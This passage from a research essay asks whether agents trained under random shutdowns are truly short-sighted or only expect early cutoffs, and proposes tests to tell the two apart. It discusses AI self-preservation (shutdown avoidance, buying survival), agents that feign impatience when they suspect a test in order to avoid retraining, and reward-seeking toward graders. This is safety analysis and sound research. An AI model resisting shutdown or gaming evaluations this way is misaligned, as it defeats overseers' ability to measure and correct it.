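Here μ is the unknown arm's true average and μ̂ is the agent's estimate of it after n pulls. The first term is the expected loss from the trials. The second is the expected gain afterwards, when the agent uses the arm only if its estimate is positive.

A simplified case shows why lifetime matters. Suppose the pulls have no noise and the unknown arm's average payoff has a standard deviation of 1. One pull then reveals the arm's payoff. That pull loses 1 point on average, but what the agent learns gains it about 0.083 points for each remaining pull, so exploring is worthwhile only if the lifetime is at least 14 pulls. An agent trained with a lifetime of 10 should never pull the unknown arm. If it still avoided that arm with a lifetime of 100, it would miss out on about 7 points per episode.

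The trained networks behaved as the theory predicted. In some settings they explored and then chose the better arm, while in others they always took the safe arm, even in episodes where the other arm was better. In those safe-arm settings, their internal activity settled into the same pattern whichever arm was better. Longer lifetimes made exploration worthwhile in more settings. The border between the two behaviours was sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points in a setting near the border, where exploring was still the better strategy. Some networks learned to explore, and others stopped exploring entirely. In settings far from the border, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

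In a second experiment, the agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every episode. The medium one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, further from the start. After reaching a reward, the agent went back to the starting corner and could collect again. The networks learned three strategies:

- With short lifetimes, they walked to the small, safe reward over and over.
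- With longer lifetimes, they first searched for the medium reward and then returned to it repeatedly.
- With the longest lifetimes, they searched for the large reward, and took the shortest route to it once they had found it.

Lange and Sprekeler then gave all the agents 100 steps. The shorter the lifetime an agent had trained with, the worse it did. In a wider comparison, return per step fell as the gap between training and test lifetimes grew, whether the test lifetime was longer or shorter. They warn that this could be a problem when an agent doesn't know its exact lifetime.

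Training did not require the agent to prefer early rewards, even though it looks short-sighted when it keeps walking to the small reward. Its discount factor was 0.99 or higher by the end of training, so the learning algorithm gave later rewards nearly full weight. The behaviour also doesn't require a belief about how long the episode will last. A fixed route earned the most in short episodes, so training reinforced that route, producing a habit policy. Telling a network with such a policy that it had 100 steps would change nothing unless it had learned to use that information.

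The experiment doesn't rule out that the short-lived agents had a built-in expectation of a short life and acted on it. Their lifetimes were also fixed rather than random, and their input included a clock. The agents that did explore took some account of time, since they switched to the nearer reward when too few steps remained to reach the better one.

Unlike waiting for 2 coins, searching the grid for a hidden reward takes skill, which the short-lived agents never learned. An agent that had expected to be shut down might discover that the cutoffs have stopped and want the distant reward, but fail to pursue it because it never practised any long task, so its behaviour would look like that of a habit policy.

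Networks can learn to use information about their lifetime if training rewards them for it. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied this to learning rules, the formulas that determine how an agent's weights change, in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They gave a learned rule two extra inputs, the total length of training and the fraction already used, and developed it on tasks of varying length. On new tasks and unfamiliar training lengths, agents trained with this rule earned higher returns than agents whose rule lacked the inputs. The rule learned to use the inputs when the method for improving it scored the agent at the end of its whole training, but not when the method scored it only a few updates ahead. By analogy, a developer who varies the hazard and announces it makes a belief more likely than a habit, while a habit remains quite possible if the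 hazard is fixed and unannounced.

### Language-model agents with longer limits

Recent work on language-model agents has changed episode length because training on long episodes takes a lot of compute. These experiments use a maximum number of steps rather than random shutdowns, but some raise the limit after training, which is close to removing the cutoffs without telling the agent.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents built on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to carry out tasks on websites. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and was trained to imitate its successful attempts. One agent was limited to five steps per task during training, so it never learned from a success that took longer. In testing, the limit was 30 steps. This agent learned quickly at first but got worse with more training, and it often declared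 tasks finished too early even though it had steps left.

The reward didn't favour finishing sooner, so the early stopping came from the limit and the short examples it produced. As with the grid agents, we can't tell from this result whether the agent stopped out of habit or because it believed time was short. The result does show that extra time alone may not make an agent continue for longer.

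Shen and colleagues also trained agents on a larger set of tasks and tested them on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites. The untrained model completed 55.8% of them. An agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 steps completed 59.1%, and it used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. An agent with a fixed limit of 30 steps completed only 45.2%, because it explored aimlessly. A third agent, whose limit rose from 10 to 30 during training, completed 64.8%. Its episodes first got shorter, then got longer as the limit rose, and it began to go back and try other pages more often.

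This matches the prediction that, with continued training, even a habit gives way once longer attempts start to earn reward. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) uses a similar schedule. It starts with few turns so that the agent learns the basics, then adds more at set intervals so that the agent has a reason to plan and backtrack. Both methods deliberately allow longer attempts as training continues, which a developer who wanted lasting short-sightedness would have to avoid.

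Agents don't always carry a short limit over into testing. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent with a moderate turn limit on AppWorld, a set of 735 tasks that involve operating simulated apps, then raised the limit for the test without further training. The agent made good use of the extra turns, mainly on the hardest tasks and on apps it had never seen. It probably differed from the five-step agent because its training limit was set to cover the successful attempts at hard tasks from an earlier trial run, and so rarely cut off good work. The five-step limit removed every longer success. Termination-hazard training at a high hazard resembles the five-step limit, because it is meant to stop the agent from collecting distant rewards.

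An agent may also leave extra time unused because the task doesn't need it. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents under a range of fixed limits and found that success levelled off beyond a certain length. Their own method sets the limit at the length that 90% of successful attempts stay within, so it can lower the limit as well as raise it. It achieved the best success rates with both 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and used up to 25% less text per training step. A test for hidden patience therefore has to reward waiting, or a patient agent will finish early too.

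### Agents that know the limit

Researchers have also told language models how likely an interaction is to end. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programs. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. In each prompt, the researchers gave the probability that the match would end after that round and told the model to maximise its total score.

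If an opponent responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperating is worthwhile only when the chance of another round is at least 50%. A termination probability of 10% or 25% meets this condition, and one of 75% doesn't. The two models reacted very differently:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
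| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's choices changed in the direction that a higher hazard calls for. Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two other models label a sample of the written reasons for the moves. At a 75% hazard, Gemini's reasons mentioned the length of the match in 146 of 148 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. Even when GPT-4o mini mentioned the high chance of an ending, it could still argue for building trust.

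The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful players multiplied, so some of the difference in cooperation may come from the opponents. But the opponents can't explain most of the sharp drop in Gemini's cooperation at 75%. Those matches lasted little more than one round on average, so most moves were opening moves, made before Gemini had any information about its opponent.

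Gemini behaved as an agent that believes in hazards would when told of a new one. GPT-4o mini behaved more like a model with a fixed habit of cooperating, which is the far-sighted choice. The study gave neither model termination-hazard training, and both are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. But the result shows that a model can read an exact hazard, repeat it in its reasoning and still not act on it. So if an agent keeps taking the near coin after the developer truthfully announces that the cutoffs have stopped, it may have failed to use the message.

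The form of the announcement also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations when they had a limit of 5 to 9 turns, but did much worse with a real-time deadline. According to the paper, the two kinds of limit differ in more than one way, because a turn limit also removes the choice between long and short messages. Still, an agent told that it is safe for the next 100 steps can count them, while it may not be able to keep track of the next two hours.

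An accidental version of the false-message case appeared in a commercial product. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to a new model from Anthropic. The model tracked how much room was left in its context window (the maximum amount of text it can handle at once) but consistently underestimated it. When it wrongly estimated that it was near the end, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished. Reminders at the start of the prompt didn't fix this, and Cognition had to repeat them at the end. Cognition got good results by switching on a window of 1 million tokens (the word fragments in which text is measured) while capping actual use at 200,000. The model then estimated that it had plenty of room and worked normally.

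When Cognition changed how much room the model believed it had left in its context window, the model stopped rushing. If it had preferred to finish early, it would have kept rushing. The case shows that at least one widely used model could look short-sighted because it underestimated its remaining room, and could look patient if it overestimated it. However, the engineering report does not measure this effect, and running out of context is predictable, unlike a random shutdown.

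### A choice that training never offered

The coin choice looks the same before and after the cutoffs stop. The larger worry is a situation the agent never met in training, such as a chance to prevent its own shutdown. In termination-hazard training, the cutoffs come from outside the agent, so the updates never reward or penalise it for choosing to shut down.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies what an agent would do in such a case. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions are the best available in every situation it visited during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored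 it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. Their proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, which are situations that the agent can keep returning to:

1. Suppose that, under some goal in the set, shutdown is the best choice. The agent gets the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can collect the reward for a recurrent state many times. Shutdown can be better only if its reward is larger than that of the recurrent state.
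2. Swap the two rewards. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour just as well.
3. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the larger reward again and again by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.
4. With n recurrent states to swap with, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

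The number n depends on the discount factor γ, because the repeated visits have to count for more than a single visit after discounting. If the agent can reach a state k steps later than it would reach the shutdown state, and then stay there, its visits count for γᵏ/(1 − γ), compared with 1 for a single visit. This total is above 1 for delays of up to 21 steps when γ = 0.9, and up to 458 steps when γ = 0.99.

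Suppose there are four such states, with delays of 5, 15, 50 and 300 steps. At an effective discount of 0.9, only the two nearest count, and at least two-thirds of the goals provably lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If an agent discounts only because it expects cutoffs, learning that they have ended raises its effective discount towards 1. All four states then count, and the guaranteed minimum rises to four-fifths. For an agent whose values are short-sighted, the minimum stays at two-thirds. Short-sighted values therefore weaken the argument that agents will avoid shutdown but don't remove it, because even an agent that looks only twenty steps ahead can have something to gain in that time by staying on.

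Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that their proof needs. The agent must learn a goal, and training must be equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. The environment must have a finite number of situations and actions, no reward can be negative, and the discount factor must be high enough for at least one recurrent state to count. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any situation it visited in training.

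Two of these fit termination-hazard training poorly. Training probably doesn't pick goals at random, because simplicity, the amount of reasoning a goal requires and the starting weights may all influence which goal it produces. And an agent that avoids shutdown could often go straight back to collecting coins, as it did in training. The rewards for those familiar situations can't be swapped freely, because they have to fit the agent's behaviour in training. Both coin agents would then have an even simpler reason to stay on, because they value the coins they could still collect. The proof doesn't cover a habit policy, because such a policy has no goal. Whether it chose shutdown would depend on which of its trained responses the new situation triggered.

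## Which behavioural tests could tell the two agents apart?

A developer can tell the two agents apart by offering choices where an agent that cares less about later rewards would act differently from one that doubts they will arrive. The developer can announce different chances of shutdown, let the agent give up some reward for a better chance of survival, or promise a reward that will arrive even after a shutdown. These tests work only if the agent understands and believes what it is told. The network's weights should stay frozen throughout, because training on the answers would change the agent being tested.

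### Announcing different hazards

Telling an agent that the cutoffs have stopped gives the developer a single observation. Announcing several hazards gives a curve:

1. At the start of each run, the developer tells the agent the hazard for that run, such as 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and makes the statement true.
2. The agent chooses between 1 coin now and X coins in ten steps.
3. The developer varies X from run to run to find the agent's waiting price, the smallest X for which it waits.
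4. The developer repeats this at each hazard, in random order, and the agent keeps no memory between runs.

If an agent fully believes the announced hazard, h, its waiting price is 1 divided by (δ × (1 − h)) to the power 10. That gives these prices, in coins:

| Announced hazard | Patient, believes the hazard (δ = 1) | Value-myopic, ignores the hazard (δ = 0.9) | Value-myopic, believes the hazard (δ = 0.9) |
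|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 0.05 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 4.79 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 8.23 |
| 0.2 | 9.31 | 2.87 | 26.7 |

The last column matters because a value-myopic agent may ignore silent cutoffs during training but respond to a stated hazard. The number of coins it requires to wait then rises as steeply as the patient agent's. So an agent whose choices follow the stated hazard is using a belief about it, but may still have short-sighted values. The two agents can be told apart at a hazard of zero, where a patient agent waits for anything above 1 coin and an agent with δ = 0.9 wants 2.87.

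This holds only if the agent believes the announced hazard of zero. Suppose a patient agent half trusts the announcement, so it averages the announced hazard with the 0.1 it learned in training. At an announced hazard of zero it acts on 0.05, so it asks for 1.67 coins and appears to have a δ of 0.95. The developer can detect this by checking the price at other announced hazards. For any agent that fully believes the announcements, the price at 0.2 is 9.3 times the price at zero, whatever its δ. The half-trusting agent's price only triples, from 1.67 to 5.08. This comparison assumes that ten coins count ten times as much as one, which the developer can check with immediate lotteries. If the price doesn't change with the announced hazard, the agent may be value-myopic, a habit policy, or a patient agent that ignored the announcements.

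A developer can also test the agent's belief about the hazard directly. Asking the agent for the hazard is a weak test, since GPT-4o mini could repeat a 75% hazard without acting on it. A bet is better, but it shouldn't be on the agent's own survival, because an agent that values only coins it collects itself has no use for a payment after its cutoff. The bet should instead be on a finished run that had the same announced hazard. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 coin if that run survived ten steps and a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying 1 coin. Both pay out immediately, so the agent's patience doesn't affect its choice. The chance of surviving ten steps is 60% at a hazard of 0.05 and 35% at 0.1, so an agent that believes the announcements takes the bet at 0.05 and the ticket at 0.1. However, the agent could still believe the announcement about other runs and doubt it about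 its own.

An agent may also take the near coin because it misread a question in an unfamiliar format. Before testing patience, the developer should confirm that the agent prefers 2 coins to 1 when both come now and when both come in ten steps, whichever option is listed first. The developer should also check that the agent turns down a reward that can't arrive in time.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models this last kind of problem. Their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended mostly on the order of the options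 and hardly at all on the size of the reward, so the near-even split doesn't mean it found the two options about equally attractive. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude family got 95% to 100% right. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

Qwen3-4B gave stable answers without a deadline in the prompt, even when the researchers swapped the options. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that a model understands the time in a question.

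### Language models told their chance of dying

A job-search study from the Federal Reserve comes close to the announced-hazard test. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues told models that they were unemployed workers who received a fixed benefit and one job offer each day. A model could accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse and wait for a better one. The prompt gave the average offer, how much offers varied, and the probability, pₑ, that "you die in any given period". Two other versions described the sale of a good or a financial asset, with pₑ as the chance that the game ended or the market collapsed.

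The researchers looked for each model's reservation wage, the lowest offer it accepts, and calculated the discount factor, β, that would justify it. In their calculation, each day of delay multiplies the value of future income by β × (1 − pₑ), which is the product of δ and s in different notation.

Average estimates of β ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Estimates for the same model and prompt typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so β was hardly a fixed trait. The stated chance of death had no statistically detectable effect on the reservation wage in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, OLMo 2, a higher chance of death went with a higher reservation wage, even though a worker who is more likely to die soon has less reason to wait for a better offer.

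The models' flat response to the hazard could mean that they ignored it or that they were impatient, because an impatient agent should barely react even if it believes the hazard. Suppose the daily benefit equals the average offer, and pₑ rises from 0.01 to 0.1. A fully patient agent should lower its reservation wage by about 0.8 standard deviations of the offers. An agent with β = 0.5 that takes full account of the hazard should lower it by only about 0.03, because it gives so little weight to the wages it would lose by dying. The coin test avoids this ambiguity because an agent that believes the hazard has to raise its price by the same proportion whatever its δ.

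The low values of β may not reflect impatience either. The job prompt included an instruction to maximise lifetime income, and an agent that followed it would have a β of 1. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit they were already receiving, which is a mistake at any level of patience. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer. The larger models made this mistake less often, and Gemma 3, the largest, nearly always had a clear reservation wage.

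Wording also had large effects. Compared with the financial-asset version, the job version raised the estimate of β by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Many models had recognised the job version as a standard economics problem, so some of the patience they showed may have come from textbooks. Cook and colleagues also suspect that a model may treat the chance of an ending as a question of risk rather than patience. A developer who announces hazards to a language model should use several unrelated stories and trust the result only if it holds across them.

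### Selling survival

Earlier, the hazard-believing agent was willing to pay for a safer ten steps. A developer can turn this into a measurement by putting a price on survival. Suppose the agent earns 1 coin at every step until a cutoff, and the hazard is 0.10. The procedure is:

1. The developer gives the agent a purse of 50 coins. Any coins it doesn't spend count as reward immediately.
2. The developer offers to halve the hazard for the rest of the run, at a price that varies from run to run.
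3. The highest price the agent accepts is its value for the reduction.
4. In separate runs, the developer starts from lower hazards and offers to halve those.

A stream of 1 coin per step is worth 1/(1 − δs), where δ is the discount factor and s is the chance of surviving each step. Suppose the agent can pay to cut the hazard, its chance of shutdown at each step, from 0.10 to 0.05. If it is fully patient (δ = 1) and believes the hazard, the cut raises the stream's value from 10 coins to 20, so it should pay up to 10. If δ = 0.9 and it takes the hazard into account, the value rises from 5.3 coins to 6.9, so it should pay up to about 1.6. If δ = 0.9 and it ignores the hazard, the stream is worth 10 coins either way, so it should pay nothing.

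| Agent | 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.025 | 0.025 to 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1, believes the hazard | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| δ = 0.99, believes the hazard | 7.6 | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| δ = 0.9, believes the hazard | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| δ = 0.9, ignores the hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the prices rise or fall along each row is more useful than any single price, because the developer can see it without knowing how much the agent values a coin. Each halving doubles the average length of the run, so a patient agent pays more for each one than for the last. An agent with δ = 0.9 pays less each time, because most of the extra steps are too far ahead for it to care about.

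An agent may pay a high price to lower its chance of shutdown because it values running in itself, rather than for the coins it could earn later. A language model, for instance, may have picked up the idea that shutdown is bad from its training text. To check for this, the developer can offer the same reduction in a run with no coins left to earn. An agent that wants to survive only for the coins should then pay nothing.

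Low prices are harder to interpret. The agent may be value-myopic, but it may also distrust the offer, expect other copies of itself to go on collecting, or be unable to work out what the reduction is worth. The developer can test its arithmetic by selling it something that involves no waiting, such as an increase from 25% to 50% in the chance of winning 40 coins immediately. This is also worth 10 coins, so both kinds of agent should pay about that much. If an agent pays 10 coins for the lottery and nothing for survival, poor arithmetic is a less likely explanation, although a run of uncertain length is harder to value than one draw.

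The developer can check whether the purchase changed the agent's belief by then repeating the earlier choice between 1 coin now and X coins in ten steps. Once a patient agent has halved the hazard, the smallest X for which it will wait should drop from 2.87 to 1.67. If the agent buys safety but still requires 2.87, it may have bought it because it sounded good, without connecting it to later choices.

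A language model could also infer from the offer that its developers approve of giving something up to avoid shutdown, so they should run the test on a copy and discard the copy afterwards.

### Promising payment after a cutoff

The developer can also keep the risk of shutdown the same but protect one reward from it. The agent chooses between 1 coin now and 2 coins in ten steps, and the developer promises to add the 2 coins to its score even if it is shut down before then. A patient agent that cares about its final score values the promise at 2 coins, so it waits. An agent with δ = 0.9 values it at 0.70 coins, so it takes the single coin.

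This test works only if the agent values rewards that it doesn't live to collect. A patient agent that cares only about coins it receives while running gains nothing from the guarantee, so it values the promise at 0.70 and gives the same answer as the value-myopic agent.

The developer can run a separate preliminary test of whether the agent values coins that arrive after its cutoff, using a delay so short that patience hardly matters. The developer offers the agent 1 coin now or 2 coins on the next step, and states that the run will certainly end in between. If the agent gives full weight to coins after its cutoff, it takes the 2 coins even with δ = 0.9, since it values them at 1.8. If it gives them no weight, it takes the single coin, and the developer can't infer anything about δ from its answer to the ten-step promise.

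If an agent passes and then waits ten steps for the guaranteed 2 coins, its δ can't be 0.9, provided it treats the coins as ordinary reward. Waiting is worthwhile only if δ¹⁰ is above one half, which requires a δ above about 0.933. Refusing to wait is weaker evidence, since the agent may doubt that the developer will keep the promise.

Cavatorta and Groom discuss this problem in experiments on people. Researchers often delay both payments, for example offering one sum in a month or a larger one in two months, so that neither has the advantage of being immediate. This removes the effect of any doubt that applies equally to all later payments, but not of doubt that grows with the wait. For the coin agent, the matching choice would be 1 coin in twenty steps or 2 coins in thirty, both guaranteed. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance at each step that the developer will forget the debt, it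 values the later option at 0.70 of the earlier one, the same ratio as for a choice between 1 coin now and 2 coins in ten steps.

Making payment credible helps more. Cavatorta and Groom mention an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger that paid students through the university's trusted mail system. A developer could keep a public record of the coins promised and credited to an AI agent, and let the agent inspect it before choosing. The developer could also offer bets, settled immediately, on whether past promises were kept, which would show how far the agent trusts the record. To check competence, the developer could offer a choice between 1 coin now and 2 guaranteed coins now, since an agent confused by the word "guaranteed" may choose the 1 coin.

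### Delayed money offered to language models

Most studies of language models' patience offer an even simpler choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. These studies don't mention survival, so a model's answer can reflect a dislike of waiting, doubt about receiving the later sum, or both.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight such choices, for example 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would switch to the later payment, and the researchers converted the answer into a discount factor. They then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They called the difference between the average discount factors under these two instructions the manipulability of time orientation. This difference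 could be at most 0.33, since the list covered discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came near this maximum. GPT-4o sometimes discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, probably because they weren't responding to the question rather than because they had a firm preference. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied so widely that the researchers compared models like it to random number generators.

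This metric has a more basic limitation as a way to tell the two agents apart. A high score shows that a model can act out patience or impatience on request, but doesn't reveal which preference it would act on without the instruction. In another prompt, the models had to imagine a national disaster in which resources were scarce and "uncertainty about the future is high". DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini then leaned towards earlier payments, which Mazyaki and colleagues compare to people's bias towards the present under stress. But a patient person would also take the money now if they doubted that the later payment would come. If the choice is 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, even a 6% chance of non-payment makes the earlier payment worth more on average.

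In Cavatorta and Groom's model, this error can be large. Suppose someone has a pure time preference of 1% per period and expects promised payments to shrink by an average of 4% per period, but is unsure of the exact rate. A researcher who takes the promises at face value will measure a discount rate of about 5% over short waits and lower rates over longer ones. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the person discounts hyperbolically and is five times as impatient as they really are.

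A model may not discount in any normal way. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money offered for waiting, then fitted a surface to the probability that a model chose the later payment. Normally, a longer delay requires a larger premium to keep that probability the same. Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer delays, even though it could reason before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved as expected, except that it discounted weakly over short waits. No value of δ × s between 0 and 1 can describe Qwen3-4B's pattern, so there is no product to split into a preference and a belief.

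Models can also look patient on one task and impatient on another. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard 27-question test of human impatience and fitted the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), with t in days. Models had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a month is worth at least $87 now to a model and about $72 to a person. In the job-search study, even a model with a β of 0.8 per day would value $100 in a month at about 12 cents. The two studies mostly used different models, but the gap is so large that the difference in tasks probably explains much of it. In the first study, asking models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

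In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) measured the point at which Qwen3-32B is indifferent between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one, and moved that point in both directions by altering the model's internal activity. We can't tell from this shift whether the alteration changed how much the model values later money or how likely it thinks the money is to arrive.

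The useful test of termination-hazard training would compare how two copies of the same model, one trained with random shutdowns and one without, answer the same questions. But a difference in their answers could come from either δ or s. None of these studies used random shutdowns in training. The models also received no money, so it is unclear what "20 cents in four weeks" means to a system whose conversation ends with its answer.

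### Changing a belief through training

All these tests put information in the prompt, and a model may not believe what it reads there. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that experiments in the prompt can't reliably measure whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, because the model may be suspicious of the claims. They instead used further training to change what the model believed its grader rewards.

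The researchers wrote synthetic news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated an invented fact as true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority preferred ordinary for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. The grader gap is how often the first copy used comprehensions minus how often the second did.

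If a model had only learned that graders like comprehensions, it might use more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or because it had read so much about them. Because the two authorities conflict and both styles appear in both sets of documents, a large gap is harder to explain in either of these ways.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included reinforcement learning but no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed flatter and near zero. They also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its grading, and 33 in the unmodified model. They trained three more models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership.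 On short Python tasks, each model showed large gaps in favour of the authority it was trained to favour.

A developer could use the same design for beliefs about shutdown. One copy of the agent would train on documents in which "blue" runs have a hazard of 0.1 and "green" runs never end early, and the other copy would train on documents in which the reverse is true. Both would read about shutdowns equally often. The documents would leave out whether agents in either kind of run hurry or wait, so neither copy could simply imitate them. The developer would then put both copies in blue runs and compare how often they wait.

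The result depends on the size of the delayed reward. With 2 coins in ten steps, a patient agent waits if it believes that blue runs are safe and takes the single coin if it doesn't, so the gap is large. A value-myopic agent with δ = 0.9 takes the single coin either way. With 4 coins the result can reverse. The patient agent values them at 1.39 even under the hazard, so both copies wait and the gap disappears. If the value-myopic agent also accounts for the hazard, it values them at 1.39 when it thinks the run is safe and 0.49 when it doesn't, so it now has the large gap. A developer who tested only one amount could easily label both agents wrongly.

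The bets on finished runs would show whether the documents had changed each copy's belief about blue runs. The extra training might also change an agent's preferences, which the waiting prices at a hazard of zero could help to detect. Validating the method is harder than it was for OpenAI, whose researchers could train a model to favour a known authority. Here, a developer would first need a way to produce an agent known to be value-myopic. The nearest substitute is to train one agent to adjust its waiting to many announced hazards and another to apply a discount of 0.9 whatever the announcement, then check that the method tells them apart.

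### When the agent suspects a test

A far-sighted agent that suspects a test has a reason to act like a short-sighted one. If it expects its developers to retrain it for showing patience, it can take the single coin, refuse to buy survival and turn down the guaranteed reward. It gives up a few coins now with each of these choices, but may protect its chance to act on long-term goals later. A value-myopic agent has no such reason to give up reward.

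Announcing that the cutoffs have stopped adds to the agent's incentive to hide its patience. An agent that expects to be shut down within ten steps or so gains little from hiding its patience if it cares only about coins it will collect itself. Once it believes it will survive, it has much more future reward to protect. With larger test rewards, the agent gives up more by hiding, but it could still turn them down if it had enough to gain later.

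A patient answer is stronger evidence than a short-sighted one, because a patient agent that recognises the test may pretend to be short-sighted. Suppose a developer starts out thinking the two kinds of agent equally likely, and a test correctly classifies 95% of agents that don't suspect they are being tested. If no agent suspects, a short-sighted result makes it 95% likely that the agent is value-myopic. If half of all patient agents recognise the test and pretend to be short-sighted, that probability falls to 64%, but a patient result is still about 90% likely to be correct.

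An agent without any long-term plan can also spoil the test by giving whatever answer it thinks the grader wants. In the OpenAI experiments, a late version of the model was much more honest when it believed graders rewarded honesty than when it believed they rewarded finishing the task by any means. An agent's apparent time preferences could depend on its beliefs about the grader in the same way. To check, a developer could train one copy to believe that graders reward patience and another to believe that they reward haste, then offer both the same guaranteed coins. If each copy's answers match what it believes graders reward, neither copy's waiting price measures δ.

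## Can looking inside the network settle it?

An agent that suspects it is being tested can choose its answers, but it probably has much less control over its network's internal activity. If the network represents its chance of surviving separately from the value of later rewards, a developer could change each one and see which change makes the agent wait for a later reward. Two studies from 2026 come close to this. Both changed a language model's choices between sooner and later rewards, but neither measured whether the model expected to be cut off, so the results could reflect a change in either preference or belief.

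### Probes, patching and steering

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, a long list of numbers, called activations, represents the token and its context. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (a small network), which transforms the information at each token separately.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations. To look for a belief about shutdown, a developer could record the activations for hundreds of prompts, half about runs with a hazard of 0.1 and half about safe runs. The developer would then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two halves. If the probe also separates new prompts, the activations contain information about the hazard. But the model may not use that information, since a probe can detect the hazard just because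 the prompt mentions it.

Activation patching tests whether the information affects the choice. Suppose an agent waits for 2 coins in a safe run and takes the single coin in a risky one. The developer repeats the risky run, but replaces the output of one component, such as the attention part of one layer, with its output from the safe run. The effect is a fraction:

recovery = (patched − risky) / (safe − risky)

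Each term measures how strongly the model favours waiting in that run. A recovery of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The developer can also copy from the risky run into the safe one, and researchers call the effect of doing so disruption.

A steering vector pushes the activations in a chosen direction. The simplest kind is the average of the activations over one group of examples minus the average over an opposite group. The developer adds a multiple of it while the model is running:

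new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

A positive α pushes the model towards the first group and a negative α pushes it away. A change in the model's choice shows that the vector can influence that choice, but not what the vector represents. A vector that only made the model say "wait" more often would also make it look patient.

### Two variables and four conditions

To settle the question, the developer must find two variables inside the network, one that tracks the chance of being shut down and one that tracks how much the agent values delayed rewards. The developer must also be able to change each without changing the other.

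The developer could look for the network's representation of shutdown risk by comparing prompts that differ only in that risk, with every reward paid immediately so that patience plays no part. Finding its representation of patience would take a different comparison, between patient and impatient decision-makers who face the same guaranteed but delayed payments.

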